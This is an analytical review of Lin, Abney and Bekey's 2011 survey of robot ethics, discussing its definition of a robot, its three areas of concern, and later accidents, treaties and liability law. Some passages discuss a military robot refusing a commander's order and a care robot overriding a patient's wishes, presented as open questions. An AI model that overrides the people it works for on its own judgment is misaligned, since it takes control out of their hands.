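# "Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World" by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2011)

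## The paper, its authors and its definition of a robot

Robot ethics is the study of moral, legal and social questions about making and using robots. Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and George Bekey published "Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World", a short survey of the field, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2011, when the field was still taking shape. In eight pages, with 46 references, they define "robot", list the jobs that robots do, and sort the ethical questions under three headings: safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. They report no experiment and propose no answers, so the article's value depends on how well it sorts the questions and whether its definition picks out the right machines to ask them about.

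By then the questions were practical. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, cited news accounts that American forces had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan by 2007. They also noticed that the Defense Department's 25-year roadmap for unmanned systems, which ran to 2032, did not contain the word "ethics".

### Authors and publication history

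Patrick Lin is a philosopher who directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly). His earlier publications, listed on Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* page, deal with nanotechnology, human enhancement and the ethics of space exploration. Keith Abney teaches philosophy at the same university, and his interests range from the philosophy of science to applied ethics, according to Cal Poly's *Keith Abney* page. George Bekey, an engineer who died in 2024, helped found the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California (USC). He published the book *Autonomous Robots* in 2005, according to USC's *George Bekey* page. In a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, Ballon and Yortsos credit Bekey with helping to build the first four-legged walking machine, the "Phony Pony", in the 1960s, and call him an early proponent of robot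 ethics.

The 2011 article grew out of two larger projects. The first was the Navy report, funded by the Office of Naval Research and dated 20 December 2008. Cal Poly's group made it public the following February with a press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), that named Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach as consultants. The report is more than a hundred pages long and deals with battlefield machines. In an appendix, though, Lin and colleagues already argued that robot ethics was becoming a field separate from both computer ethics and military ethics, and pointed to robots that might replace carers of the elderly, sexual partners and surgeons. They also explained that they used "ethics" broadly, to include social and cultural effects and risk as well as right and wrong. The 2011 survey uses the word just as broadly, so it can treat both a malfunctioning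 machine and a lost job as ethical issues.

The second project was a collection of essays for MIT Press. The authors submitted the article in September 2010, and the journal put it online in January 2011, ahead of the April issue. Lin announced it in a blog post, *Robot Ethics: A Crash Course*, as a paper "based on the introductory chapter" of the collection, which had not yet been published. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, reported the book's publication in December 2011 and described the article as its introductory essay. However, in the published volume, *Robot ethics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2012), the introduction has a different title and Lin as its only author, and Bekey has a separate chapter on the technology.

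### The April 2011 issue

*Artificial Intelligence* was an unusual journal for this paper. According to the publisher's page for *Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the journal invited "mature work involving computational accounts of aspects of intelligence", but the paper surveys moral questions and offers no computational account. The contents of the double issue, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 175*, help to explain why the journal published it. Randy Goebel and Mary-Anne Williams opened the issue with a one-page editorial titled "The expansion continues: Stitching together the breadth of disciplines impinging on Artificial Intelligence". Four book reviews follow, then three articles from outside the technical core of the subject, then long surveys on topics such as computer poker.

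The robot ethics survey is the second of those three articles. The first, a two-page piece by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, is about privacy. *Peeping Hals* (Calo, 2011) argues that robots and AI threaten privacy in three ways: they add to the means of surveillance, they open up historically private places such as the home, and they trigger hardwired social responses in people, which can undermine some of what privacy protects. The third, *Anthropomorphism and AI* (Proudfoot, 2011), is about Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Proudfoot worries that AI researchers slip so easily into make-believe about their machines that nobody can trust their demonstrations of intelligence, and argues that Turing's test offers a way round the problem.

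The paper's publication shows a technical journal opening itself somewhat to ethics, through a collection of reviews. The journal had published such collections before. Perlis and Norvig (2005) introduced a "special review issue", and Goebel and Williams had also edited a similar collection in February 2010, under the heading "The expanding breadth of artificial intelligence research". As listed in dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 174*, that issue included papers on quantum computation, the brain's cortex and the social uses of the Web, but no title in it concerns ethics or law. A year later, two papers had titles that did. Together they fill ten pages of a volume of more than 2,200, and judging by the titles dblp gives, nothing else in the 2011 volume takes up either subject.

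The two pieces also came from the same small circle. Calo and Lin were both affiliated with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, where Calo was a project director, and Calo wrote a chapter on privacy for the MIT Press collection. Two editors had included ethics among their reviews, but the journal's regular issues did not change.

### What counts as a robot

Lin, Abney and Bekey define a robot as an engineered machine that senses, thinks and acts. The three verbs come from Bekey's 2005 book, where each corresponds to a part of the machine. Sensors collect information from the surroundings, a processor imitates some aspects of cognition, and actuators exert force on the world, usually by moving the whole robot or a part such as an arm, leg or wheel.

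"Thinks" is the difficult verb, and Lin, Abney and Bekey explain it by defining autonomy in machines. A machine is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, at least in some areas of operation. It can therefore be autonomous even if a person switches it on and still controls much of what it does, so long as it handles something by itself.

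Lin and colleagues stipulate that programmers and designers do not count as external controllers, so a machine can be autonomous even if its program fixes in advance everything it will do in given conditions. They made this stipulation in the Navy report to answer the obvious objection that every programmed machine is under the external control of whoever wrote its program. Autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with free will, and their definition sets aside questions of moral responsibility and personhood.

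The table shows how they apply the two definitions. The first four cases are from the 2011 article, and the last three appear only in the Navy report.

| Object | Robot? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, a US Air Force drone | Yes | Humans mostly fly it from a distance, but it makes some navigation decisions itself |
| Remote-controlled toy | No | All its decisions come from the person at the controls |
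| Conventional landmine, toaster | No | Ordinary devices that do not think |
| Roxxxy, a sex doll launched in 2010 as a "sex robot" | No | It responds to its sensors but does not think for itself |
| Laptop computer | No | It needs human input and exerts no significant force on its surroundings |
| Sensor that drifts on wind or water and drops a payload when a switch trips | No | It has no power source of its own |
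| "Smart" mine that tells targets apart | Possibly, in future | It could sense, discriminate and exert force other than by destroying itself |

Most of these verdicts match ordinary usage, but they are hard to derive from the definitions. An armed landmine can lie in the ground for years without anyone controlling it, so on a literal reading it is highly autonomous. Patrick Hew, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, had proposed measuring autonomy by how long a system runs before it refers back to a human, which would make the landmine infinitely autonomous. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues reject that measure for ethical purposes because they consider it incoherent to ascribe autonomy to unthinking objects. Yet in the same appendix they explain thinking as "some degree of autonomy or decision-making" free of outside controllers, so each term depends on the other.

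Lin, Abney and Bekey exclude the landmine only by adding that a thinking machine has at least "an appearance of deliberative thought". That makes the observer's impression part of the test, and Proudfoot's article, which starts on the next page of the journal, is about how unreliable such impressions are. Roxxxy raises the same difficulty. The doll and the Predator's navigation system both react to their sensors, and the authors give no rule for when a reaction counts as a decision.

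A few navigation decisions are enough to make the Predator a robot, even though humans decide whether to fire, which is the decision most of the ethical argument is about. If self-navigation is enough, it is hard to see why a cruise missile doesn't count as one too, since it steers itself to its target without a pilot. In the Navy report, the authors nonetheless exclude present-day cruise missiles, torpedoes and satellites, in a list that follows the Defense Department's definition of an unmanned vehicle, but their own definition of a robot gives no reason for the exclusion.

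With software robots, by contrast, the authors allow more than their definition does. They leave open the possibility of biological and virtual robots, but a program on a server has no actuators in Bekey's sense and does not operate in the "real-world environment" that the definition of autonomy requires. In the Navy report, Lin and colleagues went further and required output beyond the "manipulation of data or pixels", but then allowed that a computer running a self-directed avatar in a virtual world might be semi-autonomous. Software robots could meet the definition if a virtual world counted as an environment and movement inside it counted as action. But the laptop running the avatar would then arguably be a robot too, which the authors wanted to avoid.

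A change in wording also weakens the definition. The 2008 Navy report called a robot a "powered" machine, and the authors had added that word to exclude the drifting sensor. The 2011 version replaces it with "engineered", which describes the sensor too, so now only "thinks" can exclude it.

The authors reply that they are offering working definitions. They do not claim to settle what a robot is, since roboticists themselves disagree, and in the Navy report they conceded that their practical definition "certainly needs to be refined". This is a fair defence for a survey, because readers who doubt that a Predator is a robot can still ask who should answer for its strikes. A statute or treaty that attached duties to "robots" would need a more precise definition, because manufacturers would have every reason to argue about whether their products met it.

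Lin and colleagues found no official general definition of a robot in 2008. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined only industrial manipulators, which had to be reprogrammable, multipurpose and movable on three or more axes. Lin and colleagues thought this too narrow, and imagined a disposable robotic insect, built for one use, that nobody could reprogram. The ISO later published a general definition that is closer to theirs. The 2021 edition of its robotics vocabulary, ISO 8373, defines a robot as a programmed, actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy in locomotion, manipulation or positioning. Autonomy here means the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention.

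The ISO definition excludes pure software, which has no mechanism to move, whereas Lin, Abney and Bekey left open whether software could count as a robot. It also omits the word "thinks", which avoids the circularity between thinking and autonomy in their definition. But the standard sets no minimum for the "degree of autonomy", so a drone that mostly obeys a distant pilot is as borderline under the ISO definition as under theirs.

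### What robots do

The authors then describe seven kinds of work robots were doing around 2010, much of it what engineers call dull, dirty or dangerous. Robots vacuumed floors and mowed lawns at home, and had built cars in factories for decades. Armies used them to spy, defuse bombs and attack targets, and police and security firms used them to guard borders and buildings. Researchers sent them to Mars and out to sea to gather data, while some schools used them to teach vocabulary or check attendance. The entertainment robots included toys such as Sony's robot dog AIBO, and humanoids that doubled as research platforms. The medical examples range from the da Vinci surgical system to Paro, a furry robotic seal meant to calm patients. Other robots minded children or kept old people company, and the authors mention Roxxxy in this group but exclude it. The last group did environmental work such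 as cleaning up oil spills and removing asbestos. Military robots are only one of the seven groups, whereas the Navy report was entirely about them.

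## The three areas of concern: safety, law and social impact

Lin, Abney and Bekey discuss each of the three areas briefly and end each discussion with a list of open questions. Because the article is short, they often give one sentence to a worry they had argued at length elsewhere, especially in the Navy report and in *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a book chapter that condenses that report. Those earlier texts contain the reasoning behind many of the questions.

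### Safety and errors

Robots run on software, and complex software contains mistakes. A mistake that would freeze a laptop can kill someone when the program controls a car or a gun. In *Robots in War*, Lin and colleagues explain why testing cannot catch every mistake. Teams of programmers write millions of lines of code that no single member knows in full, and parts of a large program can interact in ways nobody has tried. Testers cannot reproduce every situation that a robot will meet on a battlefield. Robots that learn are even harder to test because engineers cannot predict what a robot will learn, and if they could, they would not need to let it learn.

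A robot can also do harm when its software works perfectly but the wrong person controls it. A hacker could exploit the same strength and endurance that make the robot useful, and an enemy who captures an army's robot could reprogram it to attack its former owners.

Lin, Abney and Bekey also raise the risk of misjudgement, asking whether a machine could ever tell a gun from an ice-cream cone that someone points at it. They took the example from Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield. John Canning, of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, had proposed letting robots target only weapons and not the people holding them. Sharkey replied in a winter 2008 newsletter article that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing its holder, or reliably tell weapons from other objects, so it might kill a child who "points her ice cream at a robot to share".

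In the Navy report, Lin and colleagues conceded that Canning's proposal might only postpone the problem, but thought it worth pursuing as an extra layer of protection. They also doubted that anyone should demand perfect discrimination from robots, because soldiers make mistakes too. A robot that did no worse than a soldier might be good enough for the time being. The 2011 question leaves out this comparison, so readers may apply a stricter standard than the one Lin and colleagues had defended.

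Some safeguards do not depend on programming. Designers can give a robot weak actuators or a soft body so that it cannot hit anyone hard. Commanders can confine it to a "kill box", a zone of heavy fighting where they presume that every human is an enemy. "Robot Ethics" also considers the drawbacks of such safeguards. A robot too weak to injure a person may also be too weak to lift one. A robot in a kill box does not have to tell combatants from civilians, but if the commanders' presumption is wrong, it could attack civilians who were too old or ill to flee.

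A "kill switch" has a similar drawback. It lets the owners of a malfunctioning robot stop it at once, but it also gives a hacker or an enemy an easy way to disable it. Lin and colleagues describe the same conflict in self-defence. A robot that never fires to protect itself is less likely to shoot a bystander by mistake, but it is easier to capture intact.

Lin, Abney and Bekey also ask how safe a robot must be before anyone sells or deploys it. A related question is whether to apply the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back a possibly harmful technology until someone has shown it to be safe enough. In 2008 they answered "not yet" to this second question, because few of the dangers seemed imminent enough to justify halting research, but in 2011 they left it open.

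### Law and ethics

When a robot causes harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. For a military robot, the candidates in the Navy report include the designer, the manufacturer, the procurement officer, the robot's supervisor, the field commander and even the president. An army could stipulate that the commanding officer is responsible. Lin and colleagues objected that this might excuse the people at fault, for example if inadequate testing had missed a design fault. They thought product liability law offered useful precedents, though nobody had tested it on robots with much autonomy.

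The last candidate is the robot itself. Lin, Abney and Bekey argue that this is less fanciful than it sounds, pointing to research that joins computers to biological brains. A conscious human has rights and would presumably keep them if surgeons replaced parts of the brain without impairing its functions, so rights could continue in something that is no longer fully human. The argument is sound for a person who already had rights, but it gives no reason to think that a machine built from scratch would acquire them. Holding a robot responsible is also a problem because, as they had noted in 2008, nobody knows how to punish one.

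Programming robots to obey the law or a moral code might prevent some of the harm. But laws are vague. In the Navy report's example, a rule of engagement to minimise civilian casualties does not specify how many civilians may die in an attack on one high-ranking enemy, or how much property damage is too much. Soldiers use their judgement, but a robot may need a figure. Programmers would also have to choose a moral theory. In 2008 Lin, Abney and Bekey recommended a hybrid related to virtue ethics, which considers good character as well as rules and outcomes. In 2011 they ask which theory to use but do not recommend one.

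Lin explained the legal side of privacy in "Military 2.0", an article on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010). American police usually need a warrant for a search but not for mere surveillance. A robot that could detect a weapon under someone's coat would blur this distinction, because it would reveal as much as a search without anyone touching the suspect. Norms also differ between countries, so Lin, Abney and Bekey ask whose ethics and whose law should set the standard for robots.

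Several questions in this area are about conduct that may be legal. Lin, Abney and Bekey ask whether people may hand over the care of children and the elderly to machines, whether there is anything wrong with robots as companions or sexual partners, and whether robots should hold positions of authority, such as police officer or teacher.

### Social impact

Lin, Abney and Bekey compare robots with factory machinery and the Internet, which also put people out of work while making the economy more efficient. They ask what the overall economic effect will be and what should happen to the displaced workers. In "Military 2.0", Lin wrote that replacing soldiers with robots seems desirable because it may save their lives, but replacing civilian workers is harder to welcome if they cannot find other jobs.

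Dependence on robots could also erode human skills. The usual example is surgery. If robots performed all the difficult operations, surgeons might forget how, and nobody could operate during a power failure. Lin and colleagues gave this worry little weight in 2008, arguing that calculators may have weakened people's arithmetic but have not destroyed it, and that few people would give them up. The comparison is weak because every schoolchild learns arithmetic, while only a few specialists learn surgery, through years of practice that they would lose if robots did the operations. "Robot Ethics" (2011) treats dependence as an open problem and asks how a society that relied on robots would cope if a virus or an electromagnetic pulse disabled them.

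Attachment is another kind of dependence. Some soldiers had told reporters that they felt attached to robots that had saved their lives, even though those robots weren't designed to seem human. Designers who give a robot a face and a friendly voice encourage such feelings on purpose. "Robot Ethics" asks whether this is deception and, if so, whether it is bad. It is right to separate these questions, since an owner may know that the robot feels nothing and still enjoy its company.

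Environmental harm is the most conventional concern in this area. Robots contain computers, so a larger industry would produce more toxic electronic waste and increase demand for energy and rare-earth elements. "Robot Ethics" closes with the possibility that widespread adoption of social robots could cause a catastrophe, and asks again whether the precautionary principle should apply.

### The balance of the questions

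The lists contain about five questions on safety, ten on law and ethics and ten on social impact. These counts are approximate, because several entries combine two or three questions, and they don't measure importance. About four-fifths of the questions would remain if engineers solved every technical problem. A robot that never malfunctioned could still put someone out of work or record someone's private life. The survey was probably most useful to readers of an AI journal for showing how much of the subject better engineering would not resolve.

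Safety had a similarly small share in the Navy report, which listed 24 issues in six groups. The technical group contained six issues, but one of them was the choice of a moral theory, which "Robot Ethics" lists under law and ethics. The other five made up about a fifth of the Navy list. The larger change was in the rest of the list, where questions about care, companionship and work replaced questions about war.

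### What happened to the military questions

Military robots appear in all three areas of the 2011 survey. The kill box and the kill switch come under safety. Law and ethics covers the chain of command and whether machines that kill autonomously create special legal or moral hazards. Social impact includes little about the military, mainly soldiers' attachment to their robots.

The table compares the Navy report's groups with the survey.

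| Group in the Navy report | Issues | Subjects that return in 2011 | No counterpart among the 2011 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3 | Unclear responsibility | Refusing an order; soldiers' consent to risk |
| Just-war | 3 | Decisions to attack; vague rules | Lower barriers to war |
| Technical | 6 | Telling targets apart; untested first models; robots out of control; choice of moral theory | Coordination between robots in an attack |
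| Human-robot | 4 | Sexual companionship | Trust within a squad; winning over an occupied population |
| Societal | 5 | Dependence on technology; privacy | Enemy counter-tactics; arms proliferation; a space race |
| Other and future | 3 | Robot rights; the precautionary principle | Armies using ethicists as cover |

Roughly half of the 24 issues reappear in the paper, and most of those have a civilian version. Responsibility can be unclear in a factory or a family, for example. The paper omits many of the others, such as a space race, because they have no civilian version, but that doesn't explain the two most interesting omissions.

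One concern is that robots may make wars easier to start. In just-war theory, war is a last resort because it does such terrible harm, so a government that risks machines instead of soldiers may go to war more readily. Lin and colleagues replied in 2008 that, taken to the extreme, this objection would also rule out body armour and battlefield medicine, and would imply that armies should fight as brutally as possible. This answers only an extreme version of the objection. A critic can welcome anything that saves soldiers' lives and still ask whether a particular technology causes enough additional wars to cancel the benefit.

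Lin took the objection more seriously in ["Military 2.0"]. He described most side effects of military technology as challenges for society to manage, but wrote that this one does suggest not pursuing the technology.

Its absence from the survey therefore matters more than that of, say, the space race. It would have fitted under social impact, so the headings were not the reason it was left out. A later collection that Lin co-edited did cover the subject. Oxford University Press lists a chapter in it by Leonard Kahn on military robots and the likelihood of armed combat.

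"Robot Ethics" (2011) asks whether humans should obey robots in authority, but it also omits the question of whether and when a robot may refuse a human's order. In the Navy report's example, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect children behind the walls, and it refuses because it is programmed to minimise civilian casualties. The robot may have better information than the officer, but armies depend on obedience, and if robots could refuse orders, human soldiers might claim a wider right to refuse as well.

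Only months after the survey, the same editors published a collection with MIT Press that has a separate part on military robots. In his preface, which appears in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press* (Lin, 2011), Lin calls these "perhaps the most prominent and morally problematic use of robots today".

### A care robot in all three areas

Suppose an elderly woman lives alone with a robot that helps her out of bed, hands her pills to her, calls for help if she falls and talks to her in the evenings.

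Several of the safety measures fail for a woman who lives alone with a care robot. The robot needs actuators strong enough to lift her, which makes them strong enough to hurt her. Confining it to the bedroom would keep it out of the bathroom, where she may well fall. She should be able to switch it off, but if she does so in confusion, or a burglar does, nobody will notice when she falls. How safe the robot must be depends on what it is compared with. The standard in the Navy report was the typical human soldier. The equivalent here would be a typical human carer, but she may not have one.

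If the robot gives her a double dose, the programmer, the manufacturer, the agency that rented it out and the daughter who set it up can all blame one another. A household has no commanding officer whom the law could simply hold responsible. The robot's cameras also record in her bedroom, and her insurer or the police may want the recordings. If she tells it to put the pills away, her instruction conflicts with its program, which raises the problem of the refused order again. Her family also has to decide whether it is acceptable to leave her care to a machine at all.

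When a robot cares for a woman at home, the social effects reach beyond her household. Paid carers may lose work. She may become fond of a machine that cannot return the feeling, and her daughter may visit less often because the robot is there.

Those missed visits show a weakness in the classification, which puts one problem under two headings. Under law and ethics, Lin, Abney and Bekey ask whether people may leave the care of the elderly to machines that seem a poor substitute for human company. Under social impact, they ask whether there is anything essential to human companionship that robots cannot replace. To decide whether the daughter is neglecting her mother, we need some view of what the robot fails to provide. She might owe her mother visits even if the robot provided everything, but that too is a claim about what is essential to companionship.

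The precautionary principle also appears twice, but here the repetition is useful. Lin, Abney and Bekey apply it under safety to a robot before it goes on sale, and under social impact to the widespread adoption of robots. A care robot could pass every product test and still be dangerous in widespread use, for instance if a million old people relied on the same network and it failed one night.

The three headings overlap because each classifies issues in a different way. "Safety and errors" names a type of harm, "law and ethics" names two disciplines, and "social impact" refers to the scale of an effect, so one event can fall under all three. The second heading also includes "ethics", which is the name of the whole field.

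Lin, Abney and Bekey reply that the areas are broad and interrelated. They were just as modest in *Robots in War*, where they said they had organised the six military groups only "loosely". The reply is reasonable if the classification serves as a checklist, because it gives an engineer who has thought only about falls and doses a reason to think about the cameras and the daughter. The classification would be a poor basis for dividing work among regulators, because a safety agency could approve the robot while everyone assumed that neglect was someone else's responsibility.

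Sorting the issues by how robots are used can still split a single case between categories. The MIT Press collection is partly organized this way, with one section on medicine and care and another on psychology and sex. The woman's pills would belong in the care section, while her attachment to the robot would belong in the psychology section.

### Lin's five categories of 2016

Lin offered a different list five years later, in an article for the US National Science Foundation about "co-robots", which work and move among people. *Ethicist cites five considerations for a transforming society* (Beal, 2016) lists Lin's categories as research and development practices, the morality of robots, the loss of skills or interest, human improvement technologies, and anticipated and unanticipated social change.

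Research practices are the clearest addition. In 2011, Lin, Abney and Bekey asked how safe a robot should be before it reaches the market. Lin later asked how industry and society should govern the testing itself, and suggested that developers who test their machines in the real world may have new obligations to the public. A pedestrian who crosses in front of an experimental self-driving car takes part in a test without having agreed to it. The Navy report had raised a similar question about whether soldiers should consent to the risks of working beside robots, which the 2011 survey left out.

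The 2011 paper touches on human improvement only in a question about the legal status of cyborgs. The category covers devices such as a robotic battlesuit that gives a soldier extra strength, or an implant that speeds up a pilot's reactions. Lin distinguishes repairing a body from enhancing it, admits that the line is fuzzy, and argues that enhancement calls for more attention to safety and fairness. In "Military 2.0" he had already treated replacing fighters with robots and enhancing them as two ways to get a better fighter. But the category extends beyond robotics, because an implant that only quickens its owner's reactions makes no decisions of its own and would not be a robot under the 2011 definition.

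Elder care now falls mainly under the loss of skills or interest. Beal describes someone who trusts a grandmother's robot so much that they check on her less often, and Lin asks whether such a robot should override a patient who does not want her pills. The heading fits Beal's example better than Lin's, which concerns the patient's right to decide. Law no longer has its own heading, and liability for a self-driving car's crash comes under the morality of robots. The list omits unemployment, one of the main concerns in 2011.

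## The paper's examples and forecasts checked against the later record

Lin, Abney and Bekey wanted to show that robot ethics was already urgent in 2011. They relied on past accidents, comparisons with older technologies, and predictions about law and engineering. Some of this evidence has held up much better than the rest.

### Three accidents

The deadliest accident in the paper happened in October 2007, when an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 15 others. Technicians had just repaired the gun, which was firing live ammunition in a training exercise. According to Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008), the mount swung 90 degrees to the left and the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

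People immediately suspected the software, and ITWeb, a South African technology site, reported that the army was looking into a possible glitch. But within a week, an expert from the defence publisher Jane's thought a jammed shell was more likely and said "it is not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

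The inquiry also cleared the software. In January 2008 the defence minister announced that a military board had traced the accident to a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, adds that the board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also blamed a mechanical fault. One defence contractor disagreed in part, telling Engelbrecht that someone must have left off the end-stops that keep the gun from turning too far, but did not blame the software either. The full report was slow to appear, and Politicsweb later published a demand for its release, *RELEASE LOHATHLA REPORT*.

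Lin and colleagues had time to correct the example. They included the cannon among failures of military robots in the Navy report, eleven months after the minister's announcement, and kept it in the survey more than two years later. In the Navy report, they correctly wrote that the cannon "malfunctioned", but they cited only a 2007 news story and repeated the early count of 14 wounded. They were more careful on the same page about a rumour that armed American robots in Iraq had aimed at friendly soldiers, noting that later reports denied it.

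The US Navy's accident in August 2010 hurt nobody, but it is much better evidence. A Fire Scout unmanned helicopter lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland. Its program should have made it return to base, according to FlightGlobal (2010), but it flew 23 miles off course, into restricted airspace near Washington, before the operators regained control from another ground station. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and wrote a fix.

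According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), the helicopter seems to have abandoned its lost-contact routine because an operator's command reached it just as the routine was about to start. Lin and colleagues had warned about this kind of error, in which parts of a large program interact in a way that nobody has tried. To find it in advance, a tester would have had to send the command at that same moment.

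The third accident is the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* calls him the first person killed by a robot and says the robot's arm hit him while he was fetching a part. But according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Williams had gone into an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him.

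A jury found the manufacturer, Litton, liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty and awarded Williams's family $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting fault. The family's complaint was about the system's design and lack of warnings. A software error may have caused the malfunction that Williams went to investigate, but neither court opinion mentions one.

Litton tried to recover its losses from Ford, alleging that Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him in while the lock-out system was off. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim without deciding whether the allegations were true. The family had sued Litton for its own negligence, Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses, and the state's workers' compensation law shielded Ford from other claims. Contracts and statutes therefore determined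 who paid, even though Ford may have shared the blame.

Only one of the three accidents clearly supports the point about software errors. Even a well-documented accident shows only that a failure is possible. To estimate how common such failures are, we also need to know how much the machines were used. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but one stray flight in that time is not enough to estimate a rate.

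Systematic test results would have supported Lin, Abney and Bekey's case better than the South African deaths did. UAS Vision, a trade site, summarised a later test report on the Fire Scout, which had completed only 29 of its 58 missions on one deployment. Data links dropped out unexpectedly, and the space bar on operators' keyboards sometimes acted as the enter key.

### Computers, genes and landmines

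Lin, Abney and Bekey take their main analogy from Bill Gates. In his *Scientific American* article "A Robot in Every Home", Gates wrote that robotics was developing much as the computer business had 30 years before, with factory robots as the equivalent of mainframes. If so, robots would become as common as computers and cause as much social upheaval.

Gates has since become less confident about the timing. In *The start-ups making robots a reality*, he recalls that a decade earlier people had expected robotics, rather than AI, to transform work and life. AI then advanced faster than most people had predicted, and robots made less progress. One likely reason is that computers got better mainly because chips did, while a robot also needs hands, motors and batteries. The analogy may still prove right, though later than expected. Some of the social questions already apply to chatbots, since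 a lonely person can grow fond of one even though it has no body.

The other analogies are about law. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1985 that computers create "policy vacuums", in which people can do new things but have no rules for doing them. Lin, Abney and Bekey expect the same of robots. Lawmakers usually act only after a technology has spread and done some harm, so it is better to think about the rules early. In their example, the Human Genome Project began in 1990, but the United States did not ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008.

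Eighteen years is a long time, but that count starts in 1990, when there were few genetic results for an employer to misuse. A bigger problem with the example is that the delay occurred even though people had foreseen the issue. The Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for ethical, legal and social research from the beginning, and members of Congress were introducing bills on genetic discrimination by the mid-1990s. The example shows that lawmaking is slow, but it also suggests that early ethical research, which Lin, Abney and Bekey recommend, does little to speed it up.

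Landmines are a better example of delay, since armies had used them for decades before the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. But five countries later decided to leave the treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to make new mines.

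Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. The United States, which never joined, loosened its own policy on mines in December 2025. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported in November that 162 countries are still in the treaty and that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, some 84% of them civilians.

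The policy-vacuum argument assumes that law starts behind technology and then catches up. The law on landmines did catch up, but some governments later abandoned it because they decided they needed the weapon after all. States can also act early, as they did in 1995 when they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. A list of slow cases leaves out successes like this one, so it cannot show how often law is late.

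Even if law usually lags behind technology, we still would not know which problems robots will cause. Delay has general causes, such as crowded legislatures and lobbying, and there is no reason to expect robots to be an exception. But the harms came from particular features of each technology. Insurers want genetic tests because the tests can predict an illness before symptoms appear, and land mines kill farmers because they stay in the ground after the soldiers leave. To predict the harms of care robots, we have to look at care robots, because genetic tests and land mines are not much help.

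### Manufacturers and liability

Lin, Abney and Bekey thought that the law was moving towards releasing manufacturers from responsibility for their products. European law has mostly moved in the opposite direction. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December.

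The directive covers software as well as physical goods. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove the defect, a court can presume it. Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by putting a disclaimer in the contract. If a software defect made a home-care robot give its owner a double dose of her pills, she could claim from the manufacturer without finding the programmer who made the mistake.

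The prediction holds up better for purely financial losses. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) notes that the directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan's clients bear the losses from its AI agent. The European Commission also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a continuing split in the Parliament over whether to bring such rules back.

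The forecast looks wrong for injuries in the EU and partly right for financial losses. Separate forecasts for each type of harm and each legal system would have been safer. The Williams case shows that a manufacturer could already be liable for a robot's design in 1979 while the employer was not.

### Robots that decide to attack

Lin, Abney and Bekey also thought military robots might come to decide for themselves to attack. In a sense this had already happened. In the Navy report they described a South Korean sentry robot, built by Samsung, capable of "autonomous firing of its weapon", although soldiers still fired the weapons on American robots.

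Later cases are harder to classify. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not establish that any had killed someone that way. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that lock on to a target and steer themselves through the last part of the flight. A person usually chooses the target, and the software takes over when jamming cuts the radio link. The Fire Scout's operators also lost their link, but they wanted the aircraft to return to base, whereas an army that expects to lose contact with its drones in every battle has a strong reason to let them finish the attack.

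The forecast was therefore right about the direction, but it could hardly have been wrong, because it had no date and was only that such robots "may" come. Predictions with dates were less accurate. Lin and colleagues noted in the Navy report that Congress wanted a third of American ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the army fell far short of that.

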